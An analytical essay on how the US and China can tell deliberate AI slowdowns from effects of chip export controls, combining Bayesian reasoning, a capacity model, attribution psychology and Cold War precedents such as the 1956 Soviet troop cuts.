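# Telling deliberate AI restraint apart from the effects of export controls

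## Restraint, constraint and the chip controls

Most of the leading AI models come from laboratories in the United States and China, and each government watches how fast the other side moves. When a rival's progress slows, a government has to judge whether the rival chose to slow down or could go no faster, because the right response depends on the reason. A country that holds back on purpose might keep doing so if others joined it, while one that has run short of hardware will speed up again once it finds more.

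Limited access to hardware is always a possible explanation for a Chinese slowdown, because the US government has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so by late that month. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed American safeguards against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one) and said that new US chip rules could push the launch into 2027. The account is plausible, though it rests on anonymous sources, and nothing in it suggests that Z.ai was being cautious. But if Z.ai or the Chinese government had decided to wait a few months for safety reasons, the delay would have looked much the same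 to the US government.

No foreign government restricts chip supplies to American laboratories, so an observer in Beijing cannot attribute an American slowdown to such restrictions but can easily find other explanations. A company may have run short of money, been delayed by a technical fault, or held a product back until it would sell. Any of these would fit a postponed release or the pauses that US laboratories announced in 2026, whatever reason the companies gave.

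### Three explanations of a slowdown

An actor shows restraint when it could do more but chooses not to, in order to limit danger or reassure a rival. Constraint is a limit on what an actor can do, so a constrained actor is not showing restraint, whatever its intentions.

The usual question, "choice or inability?", covers only the first two conditions, so it counts too many choices as restraint. A company that could afford a larger training run might decide that the resulting model would not pay for itself. It could do more and chose not to, but only to protect its profits. Governments make such choices too. China has turned away some of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this refusal almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Others attribute it to China's wish to stop depending on American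 suppliers. On either reading, China passed up computing power it could have had, but not to make AI less dangerous or to reassure Washington.

Self-reliance can also change what kind of AI a country builds. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, toward techniques that need less computing power. In Chinese policy documents, they also found three reasons for the state's support of open models (those anyone can download and adapt): a larger community of developers, common standards and governance, and resilience against being cut off. These reasons suggest that China was preparing to compete with fewer chips, although an outsider might mistake its laboratories' work on smaller, cheaper models for moderation.

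A slowdown has three possible explanations: constraint, restraint, or a choice made for other reasons (cost, profit, self-reliance, bargaining). Each kind of slowdown ends under different conditions. A constrained country speeds up when it gets chips. A country that slowed for cost or self-reliance speeds up when prices fall or its own factories improve. A country showing restraint speeds up when the danger looks smaller, or when it concludes that its rival will not match it. The rival's caution has much influence only on a country showing restraint, so it is worth distinguishing restraint from commercial or industrial choices that look just as voluntary.

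A deliberate limit and a chip shortage can also apply at the same time. Suppose a government decides, for safety's sake, that no laboratory may train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, while a chip shortage already holds every laboratory to half that amount. The decision is sincere but has no visible effect. The shortage is the binding constraint, meaning a limit that the actor would otherwise exceed. The safety limit would bind only if chips became plentiful. By the definition above, the country is ready to show restraint but is not yet doing so, because it lacks the chips to do more. Chip controls can produce this situation, and tighter controls leave more room for sincere limits that outsiders cannot detect.

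The distinction between restraint and constraint also depends on who the actor is. If Beijing forbids a Chinese laboratory to release a model until it passes a safety test, the laboratory is constrained, but the country is showing restraint. If an American company pauses voluntarily, the company is showing restraint, but its government may be unable to prolong the pause. A rival government cares mostly about the country as a whole, so one company's pause will matter little to it if other companies carry on at full speed.

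### Compute, lag and the need to be noticed

A lack of chips is a convincing explanation for a slowdown in AI development because specialized chips supply most of the compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. By McGuire's figures, the compute needed to train a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, has grown an average of 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A laboratory that began level with the frontier and added no chips for two years would end up with about one-eighteenth of the compute that a frontier training run then required. Better methods can make up part of such a shortfall, but the lack of chips is still enough to explain why the laboratory slowed, without assuming a decision in Beijing to show restraint.

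Observers usually express the gap between the two countries as a lag, the time by which one country's best models trail the other's at equal measured capability. If a Chinese model in June matches the score an American model reached the previous December, the lag is six months. The lag grows when the leader speeds up, even if the follower's pace has not changed, and shrinks when the leader pauses. A growing Chinese lag is therefore weak evidence that China has slowed, and even weaker evidence that it chose to.

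Tacit restraint is restraint kept without any agreement, in the expectation that the rival will notice and respond in kind. A laboratory that shelves a dangerous model removes that danger whether or not anyone finds out, but much of the benefit of tacit restraint depends on the rival's response, which makes it more fragile. Suppose China slowed down in the hope that the United States would follow. American officials would have to notice the slower pace and rule out a chip shortage, cost and industrial policy as the cause. They would then have to slow American development in a way that Beijing did not dismiss as a commercial setback. If any of these steps failed, China would have delayed its own development and received nothing in return, and it would have good reason to speed up again.

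A treaty makes deliberate restraint somewhat easier to identify, since its text states what each side has promised and may provide for inspections. Without a treaty, each side has only the other's behavior to go on, and that behavior could have several causes. The attribution problem is the difficulty of deciding which cause produced it. Chip controls make this problem worse when judging China's behavior, because they are a real, public and strong cause other than deliberate restraint. How much worse depends on what the controls cover at the time, which has changed repeatedly.

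### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The chip controls are US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues them. Its first broad package, issued on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and items for chip manufacturing (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). McGuire writes that, in practice, the package banned the sale to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model.

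On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the main changes were to the chip test and the licensing requirements. The new test was based on performance density instead of the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, and the licensing requirements now covered 43 more countries to stop resale through third parties. The bureau gave a military aim, saying that the rules restricted China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". McGuire describes a broader goal of maximizing the American lead in AI by hindering China's ability to develop or run models at scale.

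A further package in December 2024 included controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, states that the purpose is to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. An official who has worked on such a rule will expect China to slow down, and will not need another explanation when it does.

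Policy was less steady in 2025. Nvidia had introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the rules. The chip had too little raw computing power to be well suited to training large models, but it was good at running finished ones. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* recounts what followed. On April 9, 2025, the US government sent Nvidia a letter restricting H20 sales to China. In July, Nvidia announced that it had been assured of licenses and would apply again. Officials now claimed, for the first time, that the ban had been a negotiating tool all along, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that it was being lifted in exchange for rare earth magnets. He also gave the longer-term aim of getting "Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", which would deny Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, an uncontested home market. Rhodium Group calls the earlier policy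 "freeze-in-place", because it held China to a fixed level of chip while American chips improved, and the newer one a "sliding scale", because the permitted level could rise as Chinese chips got better.

On December 8, 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would raise the permitted level by approving sales of Nvidia's H200, which by McGuire's comparison has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The formal rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, 2026. It replaced a presumption that the agency would deny licenses with case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau. The new policy applied to chips with a "total processing performance", the rules' measure of computing speed, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set ceiling. The exporter must show that American customers will face no delays, and it may ship no more than half as much of a product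 to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who would use them remotely.

The rule's stated aims are to preserve the security benefits of US leadership in AI and to prevent the destination country's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States. None of its written conditions depends on how fast or how carefully China develops AI, so under them China would not qualify for more chips by slowing down or taking more care. Officials do have some discretion in case-by-case review.

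Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centers abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether rented computing time counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that such services fell outside export law. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department now maintains that renting to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023. For the attribution problem, the legal dispute matters less than the fact that many Chinese firms did rent, so they had more compute in those years than the stock of chips inside China would suggest.

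A rule in force since November 19, 2026 closes much of this route. It requires a license for advanced chips bound for any data center worldwide that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule counts the capacity of linked data centers together and can cover chips already in place if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Business Times puts the threshold at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. McGuire estimates that the largest AI data center operating in late 2025 had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, so an operator needs a license well before it can offer a Chinese customer 1 percent of such a facility.

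The same rule adds license requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying US companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent Chinese and other restricted users from getting around the existing controls through data centers in third countries.

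By early December 2026 the rule was in force but had not yet had its full effect. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), dated December 2, notes that operators already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licenses, and that the agency will judge applications case by case. Some rented capacity may therefore stay available for months, or longer if the agency grants licenses.

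The policy may well change again. President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that same week that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. On November 20 he said he would forbid American companies to build data centers abroad, and TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers.

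## What a slowdown can reveal about intentions

An American analyst can attribute any Chinese slowdown to the chip controls. How much that should lower the analyst's belief in restraint depends on how likely restraint seemed beforehand, and on how much more often a restrained country slows down than an unrestrained one. Governments rarely weigh these factors evenly, because people bring their own habits to judging a rival's motives. But even an unbiased analyst would learn less from a slowdown because of the controls, and simple arithmetic shows how much less.

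### Belief before and after a slowdown

In this example, whose numbers are all illustrative, 20 of 100 countries are restrained and 80 are racing. A restrained country holds back to limit danger or reassure a rival. Every other country counts as racing, even one that slows down to save money. Without chip controls, a restrained country slows down with probability 0.9 and a racing one with probability 0.1. An analyst would then expect to see 26 slowdowns, 18 of them in restrained countries. Seeing a country slow down should therefore raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that it is restrained from 0.2 to 18 out of 26, or about 0.69.

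Chip controls make slowdowns more common among both restrained and racing countries, but the increase is larger among racing ones. Suppose a restrained country now slows down with probability 0.95 and a racing one with probability 0.8. Among 100 countries, the analyst sees 83 slowdowns, only 19 of them in restrained countries, so seeing a country slow down raises the probability that it is restrained from 0.2 to just 0.23.

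Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the same results in a compact form:

odds of restraint after the slowdown = odds before × P(slowdown | restrained) ÷ P(slowdown | racing)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a slowdown under restraint divided by its probability under racing. The higher the ratio, the more strongly a slowdown favors restraint. Suppose the odds of restraint start at 1 to 4. Without controls, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and the odds rise to 9 to 4. With controls, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.19, and the odds rise only to about 1.19 to 4. If the ratio were exactly 1, the analyst would learn nothing from a slowdown, because it would be equally likely under restraint or racing.

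The ratio nears 1 because no probability can exceed 1. Restrained countries already slowed down nine times in ten, so the controls could raise that probability only slightly, but they could raise the probability for racing countries much more. Once a racing country slows down with probability 0.8, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and belief cannot pass 0.24, even if restrained countries always slow down. To end up at 0.69 under controls, the analyst would have to start at about 0.65. Two officials who disagree about China before a slowdown will therefore disagree almost as much afterward, even if both reason well.

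A slowdown is still not evidence against restraint. An official who attributes the slowdown to a chip shortage and concludes that China has shown no restraint has gone too far. If a shortage explains the slowdown, restraint is roughly as likely as it seemed before the slowdown was observed.

Rapid progress under controls is more informative than a slowdown. In the example, only 1 of the 20 restrained countries keeps up its pace, compared with 16 of the 80 racing ones, so the probability that a country is restrained drops from 0.2 to about 0.06 if it does not slow down. On these figures, one period of rapid progress could ruin China's reputation for restraint, while slow progress could barely improve it.

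### Explaining away

Researchers on causal reasoning call this effect explaining away. The standard source is Judea Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. *Probabilistic Reasoning as Information Compression by Multiple Alignment, Unification and Search* quotes Pearl's definition, in which a second explanation for a piece of data makes the first one less credible. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) uses the example of wet pavement, which is evidence of both rain and a running sprinkler. An observer who then sees the sprinkler running has less reason to believe it is raining.

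Chinese intentions and American chip rules could be entirely unrelated and still compete as explanations once a slowdown occurred. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) states that for independent causes to compete in this way, one must matter less for producing the effect when the other is present, so that its likelihood ratio falls. In the example above, the ratio for restraint falls from 9 to 1.19.

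The condition can fail. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, point out that confirming one cause sometimes increases belief in another, and Ambuehl and colleagues note that this can happen when an effect requires both causes. Suppose Chinese laboratories could replace missing chips by renting compute abroad, so the controls alone would not slow them down. A slowdown would then suggest that something else had kept them from renting, perhaps an order from Beijing, and knowing about the controls would make a deliberate decision seem more likely. This argument had some force while renting was easy, but it has less now that the November 2026 rule covers much of the rented capacity. Even at its strongest, it supports only the conclusion that there was a deliberate decision, which might have been about self-reliance instead of danger.

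A hidden third cause can also reverse the inference. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) gives a numerical example in which one cause explains another away whenever the observer knows whether a third is present. If the observer doesn't know, and the third cause has a 50 percent chance of being present, finding one cause instead raises belief in the other. So an analyst who knows about the chip controls but not about a Chinese laboratory's finances cannot assume that the controls explain away deliberate restraint.

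The reversal is probably not a serious worry here, though. Druzdzel and Henrion also show that it cannot occur in a noisy-OR, where each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. A chip shortage, a safety limit and a lack of money come close to this, because each can slow a laboratory without help from the others.

### Capacity and choice

A yes-or-no judgment about whether a country has slowed says nothing about how much it is giving up. A simple capacity model can. Let output be the size of a country's largest training run, on a scale where a racing country wants 100 and a restrained one wants 60. Capacity, or K, is the most that the available chips allow. Each country's output is the lesser of its capacity and the level it chooses:

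output = min(K, chosen level)

When K is 120, both countries produce as much as they want, and the visible difference between them is 40. When K is 75, the racing country has to stop at 75 while the restrained one stays at 60, so the difference falls to 15. When K is 50, both produce 50.

An analyst also has to estimate output from outside, and the estimate will be wrong by some amount. Say that the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 20 points of the truth. An error of that size swamps a difference of 15. The last two columns of the table put a figure on the loss, for an analyst who begins at 0.2, knows K, and gets an estimate that happens to equal the restrained country's output. (The likelihood ratio is then e raised to the power d²/800, where d is the visible difference.)

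| Capacity K | Racing country's output | Restrained country's output | Visible difference | Likelihood ratio | Belief in restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| 75 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

With only one estimate, an analyst is hardly better off at a capacity of 75 than at 50. At 75 the signal is weak, but better measurement can recover it because a restrained country and a racing one still behave differently. About seven independent estimates averaging 60 would give the analyst as much information as a single one does at a capacity of 120. At 50 the two countries do exactly the same thing, so the analyst cannot use estimates of their output to tell them apart, however many or precise the estimates are. The analyst would have to wait for capacity to rise or find another kind of evidence.

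Chip controls weaken the signal of Chinese restraint if they cap capacity above the level that a restrained China would choose, and erase it if they cap capacity at or below that level. Tightening the controls moves China closer to the point where the signal disappears. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what that level is, and Beijing may not have decided either.

The visible difference in the table is also the amount of output the restrained country gives up. It gives up 15 points at a capacity of 75 and nothing at 50, where its capacity is still below its own limit. In the second case, China has not yet made a sacrifice that an American government could overlook. China's intention would still be worth knowing, because it determines what China does after the controls loosen.

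A country constrained by export controls could make its restraint visible again by holding back further. To open a gap of 40 between its capacity and its output, it would have to cut output to 35 at a capacity of 75, or to 10 at a capacity of 50. Both are well below the level it considers safe, so it would be giving up progress solely to signal its restraint.

### When the analyst does not know the capacity

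The table assumes that the analyst knows K. Uncertainty about capacity weakens the evidence for restraint, even when output is measured perfectly. Suppose the analyst sees an output of exactly 60. If capacity is known to be 75, a racing country would have produced 75, so this country must be restrained. Now suppose capacity is equally likely to be 60 or 75. A restrained country produces 60 in either case, while a racing country produces 60 only if that is its capacity, which has a probability of one half. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and belief in restraint rises from 0.2 to only 0.33, instead of to certainty.

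However, an analyst can recognize restraint without knowing a country's exact capacity, as long as there is good reason to believe that capacity was higher than output. For example, it doesn't matter whether capacity was 75 or 120, because a racing country would exceed 60 in either case.

Even this modest requirement is hard to meet in China's case. An analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have missed the compute that Chinese companies rented abroad, set K too low, and blamed a shortage for what might have been a choice. During the licensing period that runs to mid-February 2027, an analyst who assumes that foreign data centers will get their licenses could make the opposite mistake, setting K too high and mistaking a shortage for restraint. The controls lower Chinese capacity and, while their coverage keeps changing, make it harder to estimate.

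Economists have long worked on the same problem in markets. Maddala and Nelson (1974), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, treat the quantity traded as the lesser of what buyers want and what sellers offer. In one version of their model, the direction of price changes shows which side is setting the limit. Without such a clue, economists have to estimate both quantities when they can observe only the smaller one.

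Bode, Koerts and Thurik (1998), in *On the use of disequilibrium models in applied microeconomic research*, examined how much such a clue helps, using data from 137 Dutch confectioners' shops. Each shop's sales were limited by its customers' demand or its own capacity, whichever was lower. In a survey, 85 shopkeepers said they could have produced more, 42 said they were at their maximum, and 10 said demand and capacity were in balance. The researchers estimated their model once with these answers and once without. Without them, nearly all the estimates were less precise, and 5 of 17 differed by more than their margins of error allowed. The researchers hesitated to draw a definite conclusion from this single example, because the result would depend on the quality of the data, the accuracy of the shopkeepers' answers and the form of the equations.

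An analyst of Chinese AI is in a worse position, with only one country to study instead of 137 shops. The confectioners also had little reason to give misleading survey answers about their spare capacity, but a government might mislead a rival to look strong, to hide how it gets its chips, or to win credit for restraint that requires no sacrifice.

### An American slowdown

Beijing's analysts can reason about an American slowdown in the same way, with business and technical trouble in place of chip controls. None of these causes is as strong or as public as the controls, but together they add up. Suppose that lack of money, a technical fault and a launch held back for a better moment each have an independent 0.2 probability of slowing a racing laboratory. The probability that at least one of them slows it is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. If restraint alone slows a laboratory with probability 0.9, a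 restrained laboratory facing the same troubles slows down with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, so a Chinese analyst who gave restraint a probability of 0.2 before seeing the slowdown should raise it to about 0.33.

That is better than the 0.23 in the example of China under controls, though both results depend on invented figures. If those figures are roughly right, China could notice American restraint more easily than the United States could notice Chinese restraint, but China would still have doubts.

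In the capacity model, a technical fault lowers K, as a chip shortage does. Commercial motives instead lower the level that a racing company chooses. Suppose a racing company with a capacity of 120 would train at 100 if money were not a constraint, but stops at 70 because customers will not pay for more. A restrained company stops at 60. The visible difference is only 10, although both companies have ample spare capacity.

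Proof of spare capacity is therefore less informative in the American case. If China showed that it had idle chips, it would remove the main rival explanation for its slowdown. If an American laboratory did the same, it would prove only that it had chosen to slow down, and Beijing would still have to find out why. The same question would arise about China, since its companies also care about cost and its government about self-reliance, but discussion of a Chinese slowdown tends to stop at chip controls.

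### Where the model is too simple

American intelligence agencies faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. Soviet weapons purchases had grown quickly until the mid-1970s and then almost stopped growing. In the CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a declassified set of papers, an analyst admitted that "we are not sure why" Soviet defense costs rose more slowly. The possible reasons included trouble with new technology, transport bottlenecks and decisions to put resources elsewhere. The Heritage Foundation (1983) denied that the buildup had slowed and attributed the slower pace of purchases to rising costs and longer production times. The dispute bears on three simplifications in the capacity model.

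The model has one kind of output, but a country can slow down in one respect and speed up in another. Soviet purchases grew by less than 1 percent a year after the mid-1970s, yet from 1975 to 1984 the Soviet Union acquired nearly 1,300 intercontinental missiles and 20,000 tanks. According to a draft American report to NATO's Economic Committee, among the CIA papers, Soviet leaders had cut back on current weapons partly to free research capacity for the next generation. Similarly, an AI laboratory that releases fewer models may be saving its compute for a larger one. Having several kinds of output can also help the analyst, because a country with too few chips to make a visible choice about training can still visibly choose whether to release a model it has already trained.

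National totals can also mislead. Bode and colleagues note that a shop with too many customers in some weeks and too few in others will sell less over the year than either its total demand or its total capacity. The same is true of laboratories. Suppose two racing laboratories each want to train at 50, but one has a capacity of 30 and the other 90. Together they want 100 and have capacity for 120, but they produce only 80 (30 plus 50). An analyst with accurate national totals would see 20 points of apparent restraint, although the shortfall arose only because one laboratory had too few chips while the other had more than it wanted to use.

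The model also keeps the chosen levels at 100 and 60 regardless of capacity. In reality, a limit can change what a country wants, because planners adapt to what they expect to have. The NATO draft suggested that Soviet leaders slowed procurement "perhaps in anticipation of future economic and technological problems". If so, the slowdown was a choice shaped by a constraint. If years of chip shortages led a racing China to want 70 instead of 100, it would not return to 100 as soon as the controls ended. An analyst who still used 100 as the standard would mistake the 30-point gap for restraint.

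Finally, the Bayesian example uses a single slowdown. More slowdowns would add evidence, but even if they were independent, it would take about 13 under controls, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, to match one without controls. They would not be independent, because a shortage that slows a racing country this year will probably slow it next year too, so each slowdown would add less evidence than the one before.

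The analysts studying the Soviet Union did have several years of data, and their judgment changed over that time. By late 1985 the NATO report assessed the slowdown as partly deliberate, for three reasons. The slowdown had lasted too long for unexpected problems alone to explain it. It affected all five military services. Soviet leaders had also left alternatives unused, such as keeping older weapons in production while engineers fixed the new ones.

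Only the last of these reasons applies well to Chinese AI. A long slowdown is evidence against a temporary setback, but the chip controls have been in place since 2022 and could slow China for as long as they last. The controls could also cause a broad slowdown, since nearly every laboratory needs the same kind of chip. Unused alternatives would be much better evidence of deliberate restraint, because a country that leaves usable compute idle is not short of it.

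Extra years also help only if analysts can measure what happened in them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the CIA estimated that Soviet procurement grew about 1 percent a year from 1982 to 1984, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 3 to 4 percent. A decade after the wider spending slowdown began, the two agencies were still revising its start date, which they had moved from 1976 back to 1974.

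Even the analysts who recognized the slowdown as a choice did not describe it as an attempt to reassure the United States. The NATO draft gave mainly economic and technological motives. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, came closest to describing restraint when he suggested that Soviet leaders may have found the outside threat "manageable" and their existing purchases sufficient. But buying less because they had enough would not be the same as holding back to limit danger. The slowdown also did not lead to a matching American one. US military procurement grew by 13 percent a year from 1981 to 1985, according to a congressional staff member's figures in the Los Angeles Times.

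## How governments explain a rival's restraint

The United States kept building up its arms during a Soviet slowdown that some of its own analysts had come to see as partly deliberate. That was not necessarily a mistake, since Soviet leaders seem to have acted mainly for economic reasons. But people also misjudge a rival's motives for reasons other than missing evidence. They tend to attribute a rival's welcome behavior to circumstances or to their own pressure, and its unwelcome behavior to character. Chip controls are both a circumstance China faces and a form of American pressure, so they encourage both explanations of any Chinese restraint.

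### Stopping at the first sufficient cause

The psychologist Harold Kelley gave the basic rule its standard form in 1973. His discounting principle, quoted in Pirok's *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle* (1983), is that people give a cause less weight in explaining an effect if other causes are also present. Someone who sees a clerk working late thinks him diligent, but less so after learning that the clerk's manager was in the room. Kelley was describing how people reason, while explaining away, discussed in the previous section, is a rule for how they should reason, though the two often agree.

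In the experiments in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, participants read descriptions of events and judged how likely it was that each possible cause had contributed. One group read about an event with one possible cause, another read about the same event with two, and a third read about two causes and learned that one had definitely contributed. Under Kelley's principle, a second possible cause should lower people's confidence in the first, but mentioning a second cause made no difference. Confidence fell only when participants knew that the other cause had contributed, and then it fell persistently.

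After ruling out several logically sound reasons for this pattern, the experimenters proposed that people follow a "principle of minimal causation". People look for one cause that is enough to explain the event, then discount the rest.

American officials are in the position of the third group. They know the controls have deprived Chinese laboratories of compute, because they designed them to do so and can see the effects. An official who confirms that a chip shortage delayed a Chinese model has a sufficient explanation, and may never ask whether a safety review also delayed it. In the last experiment, however, this habit weakened when participants were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting. Intelligence analysts, whose job includes defending their conclusions to skeptical colleagues, might therefore do better than people reading short descriptions with nothing at stake.

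Psychologists have also found that people discount a cause when they are given a highly believable alternative, even if the alternative tracks the effect less closely. Chip controls are a highly believable cause, so an observer who already finds them convincing might not check, as a careful observer would, whether Chinese progress slowed after Washington tightened the rules and recovered after it loosened them.

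### Taking credit for good behavior

*Hypotheses on Misperception*, a 1968 paper by the political scientist Robert Jervis, lists 14 ways in which governments misread one another. According to the eleventh, when others do what a government wants, the government tends to overestimate how far they were responding to its own actions. When they do something unwelcome, it usually looks for the cause inside the other country, and if the action hurts or threatens it, it tends to think the other country intended that.

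Jervis takes an example from George Kennan's history of American relations with the early Soviet government. Official and unofficial American representatives had protested several Bolshevik actions, and when the Bolsheviks changed their position, the representatives believed they were largely responsible. According to Jervis, people make such mistakes because it is gratifying to have had influence and because they know far more about their own contribution to a foreign decision than about anyone else's.

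The second reason, which would apply even to a modest official, is that officials know more about their own policies than about a rival's decisions. Someone who helped write a chip rule knows its text, its loopholes and the number of license applications, but knows almost nothing about what a Chinese ministry told a laboratory last month. If the laboratory then slows down, the official will think first of the rule as the explanation. If it speeds up, the same official may attribute this to ambition and overlook the possibility that China is hurrying because the controls alarmed it.

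Professional background can further narrow the explanations that officials consider. Jervis describes an experiment in which executives from sales, accounting and production received the same facts about a company and were told to recommend what was best for the company as a whole. Their answers heavily reflected their own departments. An export control official could likewise attribute a Chinese delay to a supply problem, while an AI safety specialist could attribute the same delay to a testing problem.

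In *Reputation and international politics*, Jonathan Mercer tested an argument from deterrence theory against one from social psychology, using a series of crises before the First World War. He concluded that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute the decision to the adversary's situation and draw no conclusion about its lasting character, so a country that gives way does not get a reputation for weakness.

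Mercer was writing about resolve, so applying his claim to AI assumes that observers treat a rival that slows its AI development like one that backs down in a crisis, since both actions are welcome. If they do, China could hold back several times without gaining a reputation for caution, because Washington would attribute each occasion to the circumstances at the time. Scholars still dispute how reputations form between states, and nobody has tested the claim on technology policy.

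Jervis says observers credit their own influence for a rival's restraint, while Mercer says they credit the rival's situation. For an American official judging China, these amount to the same thing, because American pressure is a large part of China's situation. A Chinese official judging an American slowdown has no comparable pressure to take credit for. That removes one source of error, but the official can still attribute the slowdown to a lack of money or technical faults.

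Jervis also proposes that governments see others as more centralized and coordinated than they are. This habit can lead observers to see a deliberate choice where there was none. An American observer might attribute a delay at one Chinese company to a decision by Beijing when the cause was a failed training run. A Chinese observer might read pauses at two American laboratories as a joint plan. Believing that a slowdown is coordinated need not reassure a rival, because Jervis also thinks that decision-makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are, so they may suspect a trick.

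Jervis's clearest case of unrecognized moderation is Bismarck's Germany. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen believed that Bismarck had aggressive plans, when his main aim was to protect the existing order. Jervis grants that the evidence was ambiguous, since the maneuvers Bismarck used to keep the peace resembled those he had used earlier to prepare for war. But Jervis attributes the mistake largely to the impression left by Bismarck's earlier conduct.

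Senders also make mistakes, because people who have spent a long time on a decision tend to think its meaning will be obvious to outsiders. Jervis gives the example of the first 18 months of the Second World War, when Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to keep tacit limits on the targets they bombed. Each side knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side understood them. Both also bombed less accurately than they thought, so neither realized what its raids looked like from the ground.

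A government that quietly told its AI laboratories to wait could make the same mistake. It would know exactly what it had given up, and might take its rival's lack of response for a refusal when the rival had not noticed the restraint.

### Dulles and the Soviet troop cuts

John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, became the standard example of an official whom a rival could hardly reassure. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, assumed that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which depends on their wider beliefs. He coded Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union on four scales: how hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how successful it was, and how good or bad it was overall.

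When Dulles saw the Soviet Union as less hostile, he also saw it as weaker and less successful, and his overall judgment of it hardly changed. He believed the Soviets behaved better only when they had to, so he took better behavior as a sign of difficulties rather than a change in aims. Political scientists call this an inherent bad faith model. It is hard to refute because someone who holds it takes hostile acts as direct confirmation and friendly acts as signs of weakness, which also fit the model.

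Governments drew on such beliefs to interpret the Soviet troop cuts of the mid-1950s. In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would reduce its armed forces by 1.2 million men within a year. TIME's *Foreign News* reported a British estimate that this could be as much as a third of all Soviet troops. Western governments had known for weeks that the announcement was coming, but TIME called their response "confused, contradictory and uncertain".

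Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that it might even increase the danger, because the men could go to work on modern weapons. He said publicly that he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs. The New York Times, in an editorial reprinted in Taiwan Review's *Foreign Press Opinion* (1956), called the announcement a "dramatically staged gesture" made for propaganda, but said a real reduction would be welcome if it confirmed a turn away from Stalin's methods.

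President Eisenhower (1956) was more polite. In *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, he welcomed the Soviet troop cut and compared it to the reductions the United States had made since 1945. But he doubted that reductions the two governments made "in their respective national interests" would do much to remove fear. He accepted that the Soviets had chosen to cut their forces, but treated the choice as a self-interested one that called for no response.

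Bulganin, the Soviet premier, seems to have wanted tacit restraint, with both sides cutting their forces without a treaty and each cut encouraging the next. He came close to inviting this openly in the letter that Eisenhower was answering. According to a June 1956 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, which relays a New York Times account of the letter, Bulganin implied that the Soviet Union might go beyond its cut of 1.2 million men if the United States reduced its forces without first insisting on an inspection agreement.

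Dulles was at least partly right about the motive, though he may have been wrong to consider only the economic reason. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did want more workers for the civilian economy, and he expected nuclear missiles to replace many of the soldiers. But he could also have wanted to reduce tension, and a government may find it easiest to reassure a rival with a step that also saves money.

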